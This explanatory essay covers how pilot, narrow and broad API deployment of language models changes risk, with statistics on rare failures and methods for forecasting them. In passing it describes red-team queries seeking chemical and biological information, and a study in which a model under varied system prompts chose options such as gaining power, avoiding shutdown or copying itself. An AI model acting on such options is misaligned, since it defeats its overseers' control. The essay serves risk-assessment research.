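# Breadth of deployment and the risks of offering a general language model through a commercial API

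## How do pilot, narrow and broad deployment differ?

A language model is a computer program that takes a piece of text and computes how likely each possible next fragment is. It produces sentences by adding one fragment and repeating the computation. *Language-Models-as-a-Service* (La Malfa, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) formally describes the model as defining a probability distribution over strings of tokens, where a token is a short sequence of characters. Most models pick the next token partly at random instead of always taking the most likely one, so the same request can produce different answers.

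A general language model can do many kinds of work, such as translating a contract, summarising a meeting or writing computer code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) contrasts general-purpose AI with narrow AI, which performs one task or a few very similar ones, such as playing chess or ranking search results. This contrast is about what a model can do, and a company can still put a very general model to a single use.

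Many businesses rent such a model instead of training one. They use it through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send text to the model and receive its output, usually for a fee per use. Each exchange is a call. The provider, which trains the model and sells access to it, keeps the model on computers it controls. La Malfa and colleagues point out that customers learn little about how the model works inside, and they put the number of applications running on such services in the thousands.

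A firm that sells software to hospitals might pay a provider for access to a language model and build a product that drafts letters from doctors' notes. The firm is the customer business, and the doctors are its end users, who may have no relationship with the provider. The patients never use the product, but they are the first to be harmed if a letter gives the wrong dose.

Other authors label these parties differently. Bengio and colleagues call the customer business a downstream developer. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) uses "provider" for both companies. The upstream provider develops the model, and the downstream provider puts a product containing it on the market.

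A provider can withdraw API access because every call runs through its own computers, but it cannot recall a model's published weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from anyone who has downloaded them. *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023), from Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies and civil-society groups, distinguishes three degrees of withdrawal: restricting a model to fewer uses, suspending it while the provider fixes a problem, and retiring it for good.

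### Working definitions

A pilot deployment is a closely observed trial with a few known users for a limited period. A narrow deployment is regular use for one defined purpose, by any number of users. A broad deployment makes the model available for many purposes that the provider does not choose in advance. Selling API access to any business that pays is a clear example.

These are working definitions. The closest thing to a standard is the *OECD Framework for the Classification of AI Systems*, a tool for policymakers published by the OECD (2022), an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. It uses almost the same terms but sets different boundaries between them. It relates "breadth of deployment" to the number of people a system affects and gives four levels: a pilot project; narrow deployment, such as in one company or one small region; broad deployment, such as in one sector across several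 countries; and widespread deployment, across countries and sectors. An earlier draft from the OECD (2021) listed breadth among the characteristics with a cumulative effect on risk.

That scale does not depend on a system's purpose. The OECD classes a credit-scoring system as broad, although it does only one job and would count as narrow under the working definitions. The framework also works poorly for a general model. The OECD notes that GPT-3, an early general model from OpenAI, could in theory serve any sector of the economy, and that a creative-writing application built on it needs different treatment from one that gives medical advice. It then classifies only the creative-writing application, as narrow, and does not classify the provider's whole API business, which includes every application built on the model through the API.

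The OECD's own trial of the framework supports the same conclusion. In a public survey, 151 people each classified one of seven systems. Their answers agreed more for specific systems, such as credit scoring, than for general ones, such as voice assistants, and the OECD concluded that the framework suits specific applications best. According to comments that the OECD published, researchers preparing another trial left out breadth of deployment because judging it requires context about a system's development and deployment.

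Partnership on AI instead classifies releases by type of access: open access, restricted API and hosted access, closed development, and research release. The restricted API and hosted access category can include both a single-purpose hospital product and an API open to anyone, so this scheme doesn't separate narrow from broad deployment either.

The disagreement involves two quantities, scale and variety, that people conflate in everyday talk of "wide use". Scale is how many times people use a model. Variety is how many different things they use it for, and in what circumstances. The credit-scoring system has large scale but little variety. A general API with forty customers in forty trades has great variety in its first week, though its scale is still small. Exposure, the number and variety of occasions on which a failure could harm someone, grows with both.

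"Pilot" describes how much a model is used and how closely somebody watches that use, while "narrow" and "broad" describe what the model is used for. A pilot can therefore be narrow, such as a trial of a letter-writing product, or broad, such as a trial of a general assistant that testers may ask for anything.

A provider can foresee many of the purposes it does not choose. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) observes that general-purpose models typically have many reasonably foreseeable uses. A provider can write a long list of them before launch, but measuring how the model behaves in each takes much more work. In what Bengio and colleagues call open-ended domains, where the set of possible scenarios is very large, developers typically cannot anticipate and test every use.

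### Which deployment controls change

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) describes deployment as a large increase in a model's exposure to the outside world. The paper is about testing models for very dangerous abilities, and an appendix lists nine variables that a provider could adjust if the tests gave worrying results. Six of them directly concern breadth. The table below applies the paper's variables to pilot, narrow and broad deployments, a division the paper does not make itself, and gives the typical case for each.

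| Variable | Pilot | Narrow | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Few known users | One application, any number of users | Many applications, often very many users |
| Use restrictions | Provider picks the users and agrees the tasks | Product offers one task only | Written rules for customers |
| Generality | Usually one task on trial | One task, sometimes with a specially trained version | One model for whatever customers think of |
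| Autonomy | Agreed for the trial | Set once, in the product's design | Set by each customer business, within the provider's limits |
| Depth of access | Set for each tester | End users see a form or a button | Customers write their own instructions and may retrain the model |
| Oversight | People can read most outputs | Samples and automatic filters | Automatic filters for nearly everything |

Shevlane and colleagues assess scale by asking how many end users there are, how often they call the model and how many applications run on it. The number of applications is a rough measure of variety rather than size, because a narrow product can grow a thousandfold in both users and call frequency and still be one application.

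Providers restrict use differently in each type of deployment. In a pilot, the provider can decline to invite a tester who wants to automate medical triage. A narrow product restricts use through its design, since a screen with one button marked "draft letter" leaves little room for anything else. The provider of a broad API has to publish rules, such as a ban on certain high-stakes applications, and then check whether customers follow them.

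Narrow and broad deployment differ most clearly in generality. The question in the appendix is whether one model will serve a range of applications or the company will fine-tune narrower versions for particular ones. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, which can change the model's behaviour.

More general products tend to give customers deeper access to the model. A business using an API normally supplies a system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before an end user's messages, and some providers also let customers fine-tune the model. An end user of the hospital product can do neither. Two API customers can therefore offer the public rather different systems built on the same model.

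Broader deployment does not necessarily mean more autonomy. A pilot can test a highly autonomous system, and a billion calls a day can consist of simple questions and answers. The OECD distinguishes four levels of autonomy: a system may make suggestions that a person can ignore, act only if a person agrees, act unless a person objects, or act without human involvement. Broad deployment changes who chooses the level. A provider that designs its own product chooses it once, whereas on an open API each customer business chooses it again, up to any limit the provider enforces.

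Oversight weakens as the volume of output grows. If a reviewer needs one minute to read an output, one person would need about a month of working time to read 10,000 outputs, a little over nine working years to read a million, and more than nine thousand working years to read a billion. After the pilot, the provider or the customer business must therefore rely on samples and software filters.

The other three variables on the list are the tools the model can use, such as a web browser, whether it can plan across many users' conversations at once, and whether the provider ships a smaller or deliberately weakened version. A provider can set these tightly or loosely in any of the three kinds of deployment. Going from a pilot to a narrow deployment mostly changes scale and oversight. Going from narrow to broad changes generality, the form of the restrictions, the depth of access and who decides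 on the model's autonomy, even if the number of calls stays the same.

### A simple sum for expected harm

Risk, in the definition that Gipiškis and colleagues take from the EU's AI Act, is the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. For a deployed model this leads to a simple sum. Divide all the uses into contexts, where a context is a task together with the people who do it and the checks around it. For each context, multiply the number of uses (n) by the chance that one use ends in a harmful failure (p) and by the average harm of such a failure (h). Then add the contexts:

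Expected harm = n₁p₁h₁ + n₂p₂h₂ + n₃p₃h₃ + …

A pilot normally has one term with a small n. A narrow deployment has the same term with a large n, and the pilot provides at least some evidence about p and h. A broad deployment adds terms, and nobody has measured p or h for most of them.

Average harms can be added together even if failures come in clusters. Clustering affects the worst case, however, because a thousand identical errors in one day can do more damage than a thousand spread over a year. The total also leaves out benefits, so it is not enough to determine whether a deployment is worthwhile.

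*RADE* (2026), a paper on choosing how to deploy language models, gives reasons to doubt that p and h stay roughly the same from one context to the next. It follows one technology through five settings and finds that the main constraint changes each time. When a research assistant declines to answer, little is lost, because the user can rephrase the question or open the cited source. In a company with confidential records, sending the query to an outside model may be unacceptable even if the model answers perfectly. In customer support, the risk depends heavily on whether the assistant is allowed only to draft an explanation of a refund or also to issue the refund. "Failure" therefore refers to a different event in each setting, and a low error rate on answers does not measure how often records leak.

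The same change to a model can lower one risk and raise another. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that an added capability might improve error detection in one deployment and support harmful use in another. The paper concludes that evaluations have to examine the model as it is actually deployed, because evidence from one configuration may leave important questions about the next unanswered.

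The hospital product shows how the sum behaves. All the figures that follow are invented, and money stands in for harm of every sort. Suppose the model makes a dangerous error, such as a wrong dose, in one letter out of 1,000. In a pilot of 10,000 calls that comes to ten errors. The doctors know they are testing something new, read each draft closely and catch nine of the ten. One letter in 10,000 then harms a patient. If the average harm is $5,000, the expected harm of the pilot is 10,000 × 1/10,000 × $5,000, or $5,000. (A pilot of this size could also, by luck, show no harm at all.)

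The firm now puts the product on sale, and hospitals make 1 million calls. If nothing else changes, expected harm rises a hundredfold to $500,000. But doctors who have used the product for months may skim the drafts. If they catch half of the errors instead of nine in ten, 500 bad letters reach patients and expected harm is $2.5 million. This further fivefold increase comes entirely from weaker oversight, since the model and the purpose are the same as before.

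Finally, the provider sells the model to anyone, and the total reaches 1 billion calls. The $500,000 can't simply be multiplied by another thousand to get $500 million, because nearly all the new calls have nothing to do with hospital letters, so each context needs its own line. The table assumes that doctors still check letters as carefully as in the pilot.

| Context | Calls | Chance of harmful failure | Average harm | Expected harm |
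|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital letters | 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | $5,000 | $500,000 |
| Product descriptions for web shops | 900 million | 1 in 1,000 | $1 | $900,000 |
| Help with computer code | 98 million | 1 in 10,000 | $100 | $980,000 |
| Advice on medicines at home, low guess | 1 million | 1 in 1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Advice on medicines at home, high guess | the same 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | $1 million | $1 billion |

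The total is about $3.4 million with the low guess and about $1 billion with the high one. The whole difference comes from one call in every thousand, in an app that neither the provider nor the hospital firm tested. The web shops account for 90 per cent of the traffic but hardly affect the total.

Under the low guess, the average harm per call is about a third of a cent, compared with 50 cents for a hospital letter. Broad deployment can therefore be much safer per use than narrow deployment in a dangerous field, because an enormous number of its uses are trivial. The stronger objection to broad deployment is that its total harm is harder to predict. If the checks hold, the provider can use the pilot to roughly predict the harm from a hundredfold increase in hospital letters. But its estimates for the new contexts range from a few million dollars to a billion, and handling more hospital letters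 will not narrow that range.

### Two hard cases

An autocomplete tool that finishes sentences in e-mail and has hundreds of millions of users would be widespread, the top level on the OECD's scale. Under the working definitions it would be narrow, because it has one purpose that its maker chose. A narrow tool can still cause a lot of harm if it is used often enough. If 300 million people each accept ten suggestions a day, the tool is used 3 billion times daily. A harm that costs $10 and occurs in one use out of a million would then cost about $11 million a year, more than three times the low estimate for the billion calls above.

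People also use the tool to write e-mails on all kinds of subjects, including condolences, invoices and medical news. Its deployment is still narrow, because it only suggests a few words at a time and the writer can ignore them, which limits both p and h. Its maker can also collect a realistic sample of use and measure the failures. If the company added a box in which users could ask for a whole message on any subject, with research or advice included, the tool would move towards broad deployment even if the number of users stayed the same.

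The opposite case is giving a few partners a preview of a model with dangerous skills, such as finding and exploiting flaws in widely used software. A preview with ten known companies, a fixed period and close monitoring meets every condition of a pilot. Partnership on AI similarly recommends putting the most advanced models into limited, experimental settings before considering full deployment. A small n lowers the sum, but the sum can still be large if h is enormous. Shevlane and colleagues warn that even a restrictive and scaled-back deployment could pose extreme risk if the model is sufficiently capable and poorly aligned, meaning that it does not reliably behave as its makers intend.

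By "extreme" they mean damage such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. If a failure on that scale causes $200 billion in damage, and each of 10,000 calls has a one-in-a-million chance of causing one, the expected harm is $2 billion. That is about twice the high estimate for the model sold to all customers. This probability is also invented, and nobody could check it by watching 10,000 calls. The preview is still a pilot, because the term describes how many people use the model and how closely the provider watches them. Its safety depends on what the model can do, what the partners may ask of it, and how well they guard their access.

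## Why can a model pass its tests and still fail in broad use?

A provider may run thousands of tests on a model before release, and customers may then make millions of calls a day. A failure too rare to appear in the tests can therefore occur daily in use. Customers also ask for things that nobody tested, which is a separate problem. To isolate the effect of scale, suppose that tests and real use contain the same kinds of request in the same proportions and differ only in the number of calls.

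### Small probabilities over many calls

Let p be the chance that a single call ends in a failure, and suppose that calls are independent, so that the outcome of one reveals nothing about the next. One call goes well with probability 1 − p. Two calls both go well with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and n calls all go well with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. What remains is the chance that something goes wrong at least once:

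Chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The expected number of failures is simply n × p. For a failure that occurs once in a million calls, the two quantities grow like this:

| Calls | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 3 million | 3 | 95% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | Practically 100% |

A pilot of 10,000 calls, the size of the hospital trial, has a 99% chance of missing this failure. At a billion calls the failure is certain to appear, probably between 940 and 1,060 times. The risk per call is the same in every row. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that events nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent once the public uses a model.

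The two right-hand columns are easy to confuse. A model that receives a million queries a day and fails on one in a million will fail once a day on average, but about 37% of days would pass without a failure and about 26% would have two or more. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses this example, and a footnote equates the chance of a daily failure with 1, which is actually the average number of failures per day.

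Real calls are not fully independent. A customer's product may send nearly the same text thousands of times, and if the model handles that text badly, the failures cluster. Long periods without failures then become more likely, so a provider can take longer to notice a problem.

The same multiplication applies to rare situations among users. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of active users of the company's consumer chatbot have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent in a given week. Çelebi (2025), in *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts*, reports more than 800 million weekly users, so this share is about 1.2 million people a week. A random sample of 500 users would have a 47% chance of including none of them.

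This figure is a rate of distress among users, not of model failure. The model fails only if it answers a distressed user badly, which OpenAI measured separately. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, automated graders scored the new version of its GPT-5 model as 91% compliant with the behaviour OpenAI wanted, up from 77% for the previous version. The remaining 9% can't be used to estimate how many of the 1.2 million people received bad answers, because OpenAI picked those conversations for being likely to produce bad answers and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic.

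For ordinary traffic, OpenAI estimates that non-compliant responses in this area fell by 65%, but it does not give the rate before or after the drop. The published figures are consistent with one in 100 of the people concerned receiving a bad answer, which would be 12,000 people a week, or one in 10,000, which would be 120.

Rare conversations are difficult even to count, a problem OpenAI compares to testing for rare diseases. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is of the kind a provider wants to find, and its filter wrongly flags 1% of the others. The filter then flags about 100 ordinary conversations for every relevant one. Searching traffic for rare model failures is difficult for the same reason.

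### What a clean test run can show

So far p was known. In practice a provider knows its test results and wants to work back to p. Suppose that it runs m independent tests and sees no failure. If the true failure rate were p, a clean run like this would happen with probability (1 − p)ᵐ. A conventional upper bound is the value of p at which that probability drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ᵐ = 0.05

m × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

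p ≈ 3/m

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the last line uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. After m tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/m.

The rule has been used in medicine, where a short run of successful operations can make a technique look safer than it is. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a reminder mainly for surgeons, takes the rule from a 1983 paper by the Canadian statistician Hanley, "If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?" A surgeon who has done 30 operations without a certain complication can't rule out that it affects one patient in ten.

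If a model passes 3,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is one in 1,000 calls. At 10 million calls a day, it could still fail 10,000 times a day. The provider would need 30 million tests without a failure, equal to three days of traffic, to lower the bound to one expected failure a day. At any volume, ruling out more than one expected failure in a period takes about three times as many tests as there will be calls in that period.

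The figure of 10,000 failures a day comes from a cautious bound on the failure rate, not an estimate of the likely rate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that a cautious bound can backfire when later calculations treat it as the likely value. They prefer a Bayesian calculation, which starts from what people already believed about the rate and updates it with the test result. The starting belief matters a great deal when the tests find no failures. If every rate from 0 to 1 seemed equally likely beforehand, the average estimate after 3,000 clean tests is one in 3,002, or about 3,300 failures a day. Another common starting point, which gives more weight to rates near 0 and 1, halves that number. Evidence from similar models could change it much more.

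A clean run is still good evidence about common failures. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows this for a set of 520 test prompts by comparing two models, one of which fails half as often as the other. The chances of a clean run given below come from the same formula.

| Failure rate of the worse model | Worse model passes all 520 | Better model passes all 520 |
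|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 77% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 99.7% |

A clean run favours the better model by about 14 to 1 in the first row, but hardly at all in the last, where both models almost always pass. Kaur, who works at a security company's research lab, concludes that ordinary test sets suit frequent kinds of harm but are several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

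Skilled attackers can provide stronger evidence than a longer list of prompts. In Kaur's illustration, an attack procedure would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. A single failed attack would then provide as much evidence as roughly 4,400 ordinary prompts do for distinguishing a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 2,000. But such an attack helps to determine whether a model can produce a harmful output under pressure, not how often ordinary users will encounter one.

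The rule of three also assumes independent tests. A provider that writes 100 versions of each of 30 questions has 3,000 tests. But if all versions of a question pass or fail together, it effectively has 30, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 10% instead of 0.1%.

Clustering of failures can also help testers if they know which inputs to test. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, calculate that random sampling needs about 10 million tests to measure a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate. They then examined school arithmetic problems, each with about 100,000 versions in which a computer had varied the names and numbers. Failures were concentrated on a few values. In one problem about juggling balls, 82% of a model's errors occurred in versions with the fraction 2/7.

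One method learns which input values tend to cause failures, tests those more often, and then corrects the result for the uneven sampling. At best, it needed 156 times fewer model runs for the same precision. It also showed that two models, both more than 99.9% accurate on one problem, had failure rates that differed by a factor of 2.4. The reduction in model runs depends on having a list of everything that can vary in a request, which a general API doesn't have.

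### Forecasting failures that did not appear in the tests

Some passes are much closer to failure than others, but a pass-or-fail result doesn't record the difference. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses that difference to predict failures in a large deployment from a small test in which none occurred. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

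A model can answer the same query differently each time, so a query that gets a safe answer today may get a harmful one on the thousandth try. The elicitation probability of a query is the probability that the model's answer to it will show the unwanted behaviour. A tester can estimate it by sending the same query many times. If the behaviour is producing one exact sentence, a tester with access to the model's internal probabilities can calculate it directly.

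These probabilities are often small but not zero. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models. When they took only the most likely answer to each request, one model with 8 billion parameters responded harmfully to 1.6% of them. When they drew 10,000 random answers to each, the same model responded harmfully at least once to 74%. They also tried 25 rewordings of one request, none meant as an attack, and the most effective raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from about 1 in 8 million to 28%.

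With a probability for every query, Jones and colleagues define the risk of a deployment in several ways. Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among all n queries, which roughly measures how well the most effective query works. Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one bad output when each query gets one answer:

Aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

This is the earlier formula with a separate p for each query. The two measures can differ greatly. If 10,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000, worst-query risk is 0.01%, but aggregate risk is 63%. A third measure, behaviour frequency, is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50%.

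The forecast concerns the highest probabilities, and most of these are so close to zero that they are hard to compare on an ordinary scale. The researchers therefore convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

Score = −log(−log p)

The logarithms are natural. A probability of one in a million has a score of about −2.6, one in 100 has −1.5, and one in two has 0.4. A higher score means a higher probability, and the scale spreads out the very small probabilities.

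Next they rank the test queries by score and keep the ten highest. With 1,000 test queries, the tenth-highest score marks roughly the level that one query in 100 reaches, and the highest marks the level that one in 1,000 reaches. They plot the logarithm of that share against the score and fit a straight line through the ten points. If S is the share of queries above a given score, the line is

log S = a × score + b

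where a is negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores. To forecast the worst of n queries, they set S to 1/n, solve for the score and convert it back into a probability.

To illustrate the extrapolation, suppose the fitted line passes through a score of −2.6 at one query in 100 and −2.0 at one in 1,000. The score then rises by 0.6 for every tenfold increase in queries.

| Queries | Score on the line | Probability for the worst query |
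|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.6 | 1 in 700,000 |
| 1,000 (the test) | −2.0 | 1 in 1,600 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −1.4 | 1 in 58 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −0.8 | 1 in 9 |

A tester who sent each of the 1,000 queries once would very probably see no failure. Yet the line indicates that one query in 100,000 similar ones would get a harmful answer about one in every nine times it was sent.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples, explains why we might expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws follows one of three families of distributions as the sample grows. For one of them, the Gumbel family, the logarithm of the share above a score falls in a straight line at the high end. Jones and colleagues, who call their procedure the Gumbel-tail method, give an intuitive reason why elicitation scores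 should belong to this family but don't prove it, so the method has to be judged by how accurate its forecasts are.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The misuse tests covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a language model wrote 100,000 queries meant to extract harmful information, and the researchers measured how readily four Anthropic models would supply it. They split the queries into small sets of 100 to 1,000, which represented the provider's tests, and large sets of 10,000 to 90,000, which represented deployment. They used the small sets to forecast the risk from the worst query in the large sets, then compared the forecast with the actual value.

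The log-normal method, used for comparison, fits a bell curve to the scores of all the test queries instead of fitting a line to the top ten. The next table includes the misuse tests and a test with system prompts, described below. Where the table gives an error as a factor, the factor is calculated from the average error on a logarithmic scale.

| Forecast | Measure of accuracy | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
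|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse: worst query | Average error | Factor of 50 | Factor of 250 |
| Misuse: worst query | Share of underestimates | 34% | 72% |
| Misuse: at least one harmful output, from 1,000 tests | Average error | Factor of 20 | Factor of 300 |
| System prompts: worst case on one question | Average difference in probability | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| System prompts: share that lead to a misaligned choice | Average error | Factor of 11 | Factor of 12,500 |

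Across all settings, 72% of the Gumbel-tail forecasts of worst-query risk in the misuse tests came within a factor of ten of the true value. The share was 86% for forecasts that extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000. The log-normal method produced twice as many underestimates as the Gumbel-tail method. Underestimates matter most for safety because they make a provider too confident.

The forecasts were off by a factor of 50 on average, although 72% were within a factor of ten. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of 3,000 or more on average. The method was therefore usually about right but sometimes badly wrong. Many of the large misses probably involved probabilities too small to matter much in practice, since the average difference between forecast and actual probabilities was below 0.02.

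The values are tiny because, for most of the misuse tests, the researchers calculated the probability of one exact harmful sentence, although a model could give the same information in many other words. In a smaller check, they sampled 100 to 500 answers per query from one model and searched them for a telltale keyword. Forecasts of worst-query risk were then off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. When the highest probability was below 50% in the test and above 50% in the deployment, the method predicted the crossing 75% of the time.

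The test with system prompts is closer to an API provider's situation, because each prompt resembles the instructions of one business customer. Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales, medicine and education, with different tones and levels of detail. Under these prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions that offered a misaligned option, such as gaining power, avoiding a shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The researchers wanted to know whether they could use a few hundred system prompts to predict how the model would behave under the worst of tens of thousands.

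The forecast for the worst system prompt was off by 0.05 on average, and about 24% of forecasts were too low. In the cases that matter most to a provider, where no tested prompt made the misaligned answer more likely than not, the average error rose to 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the log-normal method. The two methods did about equally well when the researchers averaged each system prompt's results over ten questions. A model's choice between two written options may also be weak evidence of what it does when it can act freely.

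Results were more modest in a practical trial, where researchers used the forecasts to choose which of two models a tester should pay to write attack queries. One model was cheap and could write many queries, while the other was expensive but wrote better ones. The forecasts picked the right model 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the model that won more often. When the resulting risks differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

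The design limits how far a provider can rely on these results. Language models wrote all the queries and system prompts, and the test and deployment queries came from the same source, so the experiments did not test a change in the kind of request. The forecasts covered at most three orders of magnitude, but going from 1,000 tests to a billion calls takes six. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend that far but did not check, because doing so would have taken millions or billions of queries. The slope also depends on just ten noisy points. In the invented example, a rise of 0.3 per tenfold step instead of 0.6 would lower the forecast for 100,000 queries from 11% to 1.7%.

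### Later tests and improvements

Much of the later work tries to measure rare probabilities with less computation. Angell and colleagues estimate the probability of a harmful answer in any wording, rather than the probability of one exact sentence. They alter a copy of the model so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample from the copy, and weight each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than asking the original model repeatedly.

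They also used the results to accurately predict the worst risk on queries they had held back. But they tested on 30% of 7,725 queries and predicted the other 70%, extrapolating by a factor of little more than two. Their method also needs the model's weights, so an outside tester with only API access can't use it. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) presents a separate technique that produces probabilities for individual rare events, which could also be used in the 2025 forecasts.

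*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only API access. It moves step by step towards prompts that provoke more extreme behaviour and tracks how improbable each step was. The researchers used as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models produce excessively long answers. However, a mathematical procedure generates the prompts, and the researchers state that the resulting probabilities do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) replays real conversations, which gives more realistic requests, but Eshra and colleagues note that this approach becomes less precise when events are rare enough.

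The most direct test of the forecasting method so far gave a less favourable result. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied it to real user prompts that a public dataset of chatbot conversations marks as toxic. The behaviour being forecast was a reply that begins with an offensive word. For all eleven models, the forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At the worst size for each model, the true value was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast. The error was not consistently larger or smaller for larger models.

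These forecasts used only 44 test prompts, less than half the smallest number used in the original paper. Schwarzer and Niekum also ran the method with 5,000 test prompts and 50,000 deployment prompts, on five measures that included the length and toxicity of conversations. The average forecast was too high on four of the five. So a larger test set does not guarantee an accurate forecast, although the severe underestimates came from small test sets.

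In their analysis, chance variation in the top ten scores usually makes the forecast too high, while a tail that curves instead of following a straight line can push it either way. The most dangerous error arises when a rare kind of request is missing from the tests. In one of their experiments, specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A test set of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of them, while a deployment of 891 has a 94% chance of containing at least one. When the tests miss these attacks, the line describes only the ordinary prompts, and the worst case lies far above it.

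Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. They fine-tuned models so that the highest risk scores lay closer to the line. In a game where a small model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made leaks much less likely. On the toxic prompts, an earlier attempt left the models unable to give usable replies, but a gentler version cut the squared error by a factor of about three. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the approach would work for the much larger models that providers sell.

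More tests make it less likely that a rare kind of request is missing from the test set by chance. They do not help with kinds of request that customers start sending only after release, because no sample of earlier requests contains them.

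## How well do a provider's tests match real use?

When OpenAI opened its first API to outside businesses and researchers in June 2020, it worried most about influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway public opinion. It designed its rules and detection systems mainly to catch misleading political content, along with malware written with its coding model. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company caught and stopped hundreds of actors misusing GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes. OpenAI had not anticipated some of these, and others were more common than it expected. The paper's examples are spam for dubious medical products and role play of racist fantasies.

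The same expectation led OpenAI to limit the length of text that customers could generate as a safeguard, because people in earlier influence operations had written long misleading texts by hand. A pilot of long-form writing later showed that these limits had little effect on how often customers broke the rules. The company came to think that short posts drawing attention to misleading content could be the greater risk.

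OpenAI did not publish how often each kind of misuse occurred, and it could count only the misuse it detected. Its account therefore shows that the forecast was too narrow, but not by how much.

OpenAI gave several reasons why academic benchmarks, the standard sets of questions that researchers use to compare models, did not adequately test for real use. Some benchmarks covered only a narrow problem, such as gender bias about occupations, while others grouped every problem under "toxicity". Many did not account for who was using the model and for what. Some used multiple-choice questions, although customers mostly want the model to write text, and the test prompts differed in style from real ones. The benchmarks also missed kinds of output that tended to accompany misuse, such as erotic content, and did not check whether a model followed a safety instruction in its prompt. That last omission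 matters a great deal on an API, because customer businesses put many of their safety rules in the system prompt.

Derczynski, Kirk and colleagues (2023) argue in *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* that general lists of harms are too broad for assessing a particular application, since false information may be a high risk when someone asks about politics and a low one in creative writing. Fixed benchmarks lose value as language changes and as the people who train models learn which failures the benchmarks measure.

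### Why a larger test does not correct the wrong mix

Like expected harm, a model's overall failure rate is a sum over the kinds of request it receives. Each kind adds its share of the total (s) times the model's failure rate on it (f):

Overall failure rate = s₁f₁ + s₂f₂ + s₃f₃ + …

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model fails on 1 in 10,000 coding questions and 1 in 1,000 health questions. If 90% of a provider's test questions are about coding and 10% are about health, the expected failure rate is 19 per 100,000 requests. But if customers send equal numbers of each, the real rate is 55 per 100,000. Running ten times as many tests with the same mix would make the provider's estimate more precise, but the real rate would still be almost three times as high.

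The provider can correct this error once it knows the real shares, because it has measured both failure rates. It cannot do this for kinds of request that its tests leave out.

### Replaying real conversations with a new model

A provider that already serves many users can take its test requests from them. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a team at OpenAI calls this deployment simulation. It works in five steps:

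1. The team draws a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and removes identifying information. It cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages, which discards the old model's reply and everything that followed.
2. The candidate model, which the company has not yet released, writes a new reply to that last message. It sees the earlier part of the conversation, including the old model's earlier replies.
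3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. A grading model checks every new reply against a fixed description of each known kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies that it flags becomes the forecast for real use.
5. If the company releases the model, the team applies the same grading to real conversations with it and compares the two rates.

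The simulation covers one reply per conversation, so it does not show how users would react to the new model or adapt to it over time. The team tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement in the estimates.

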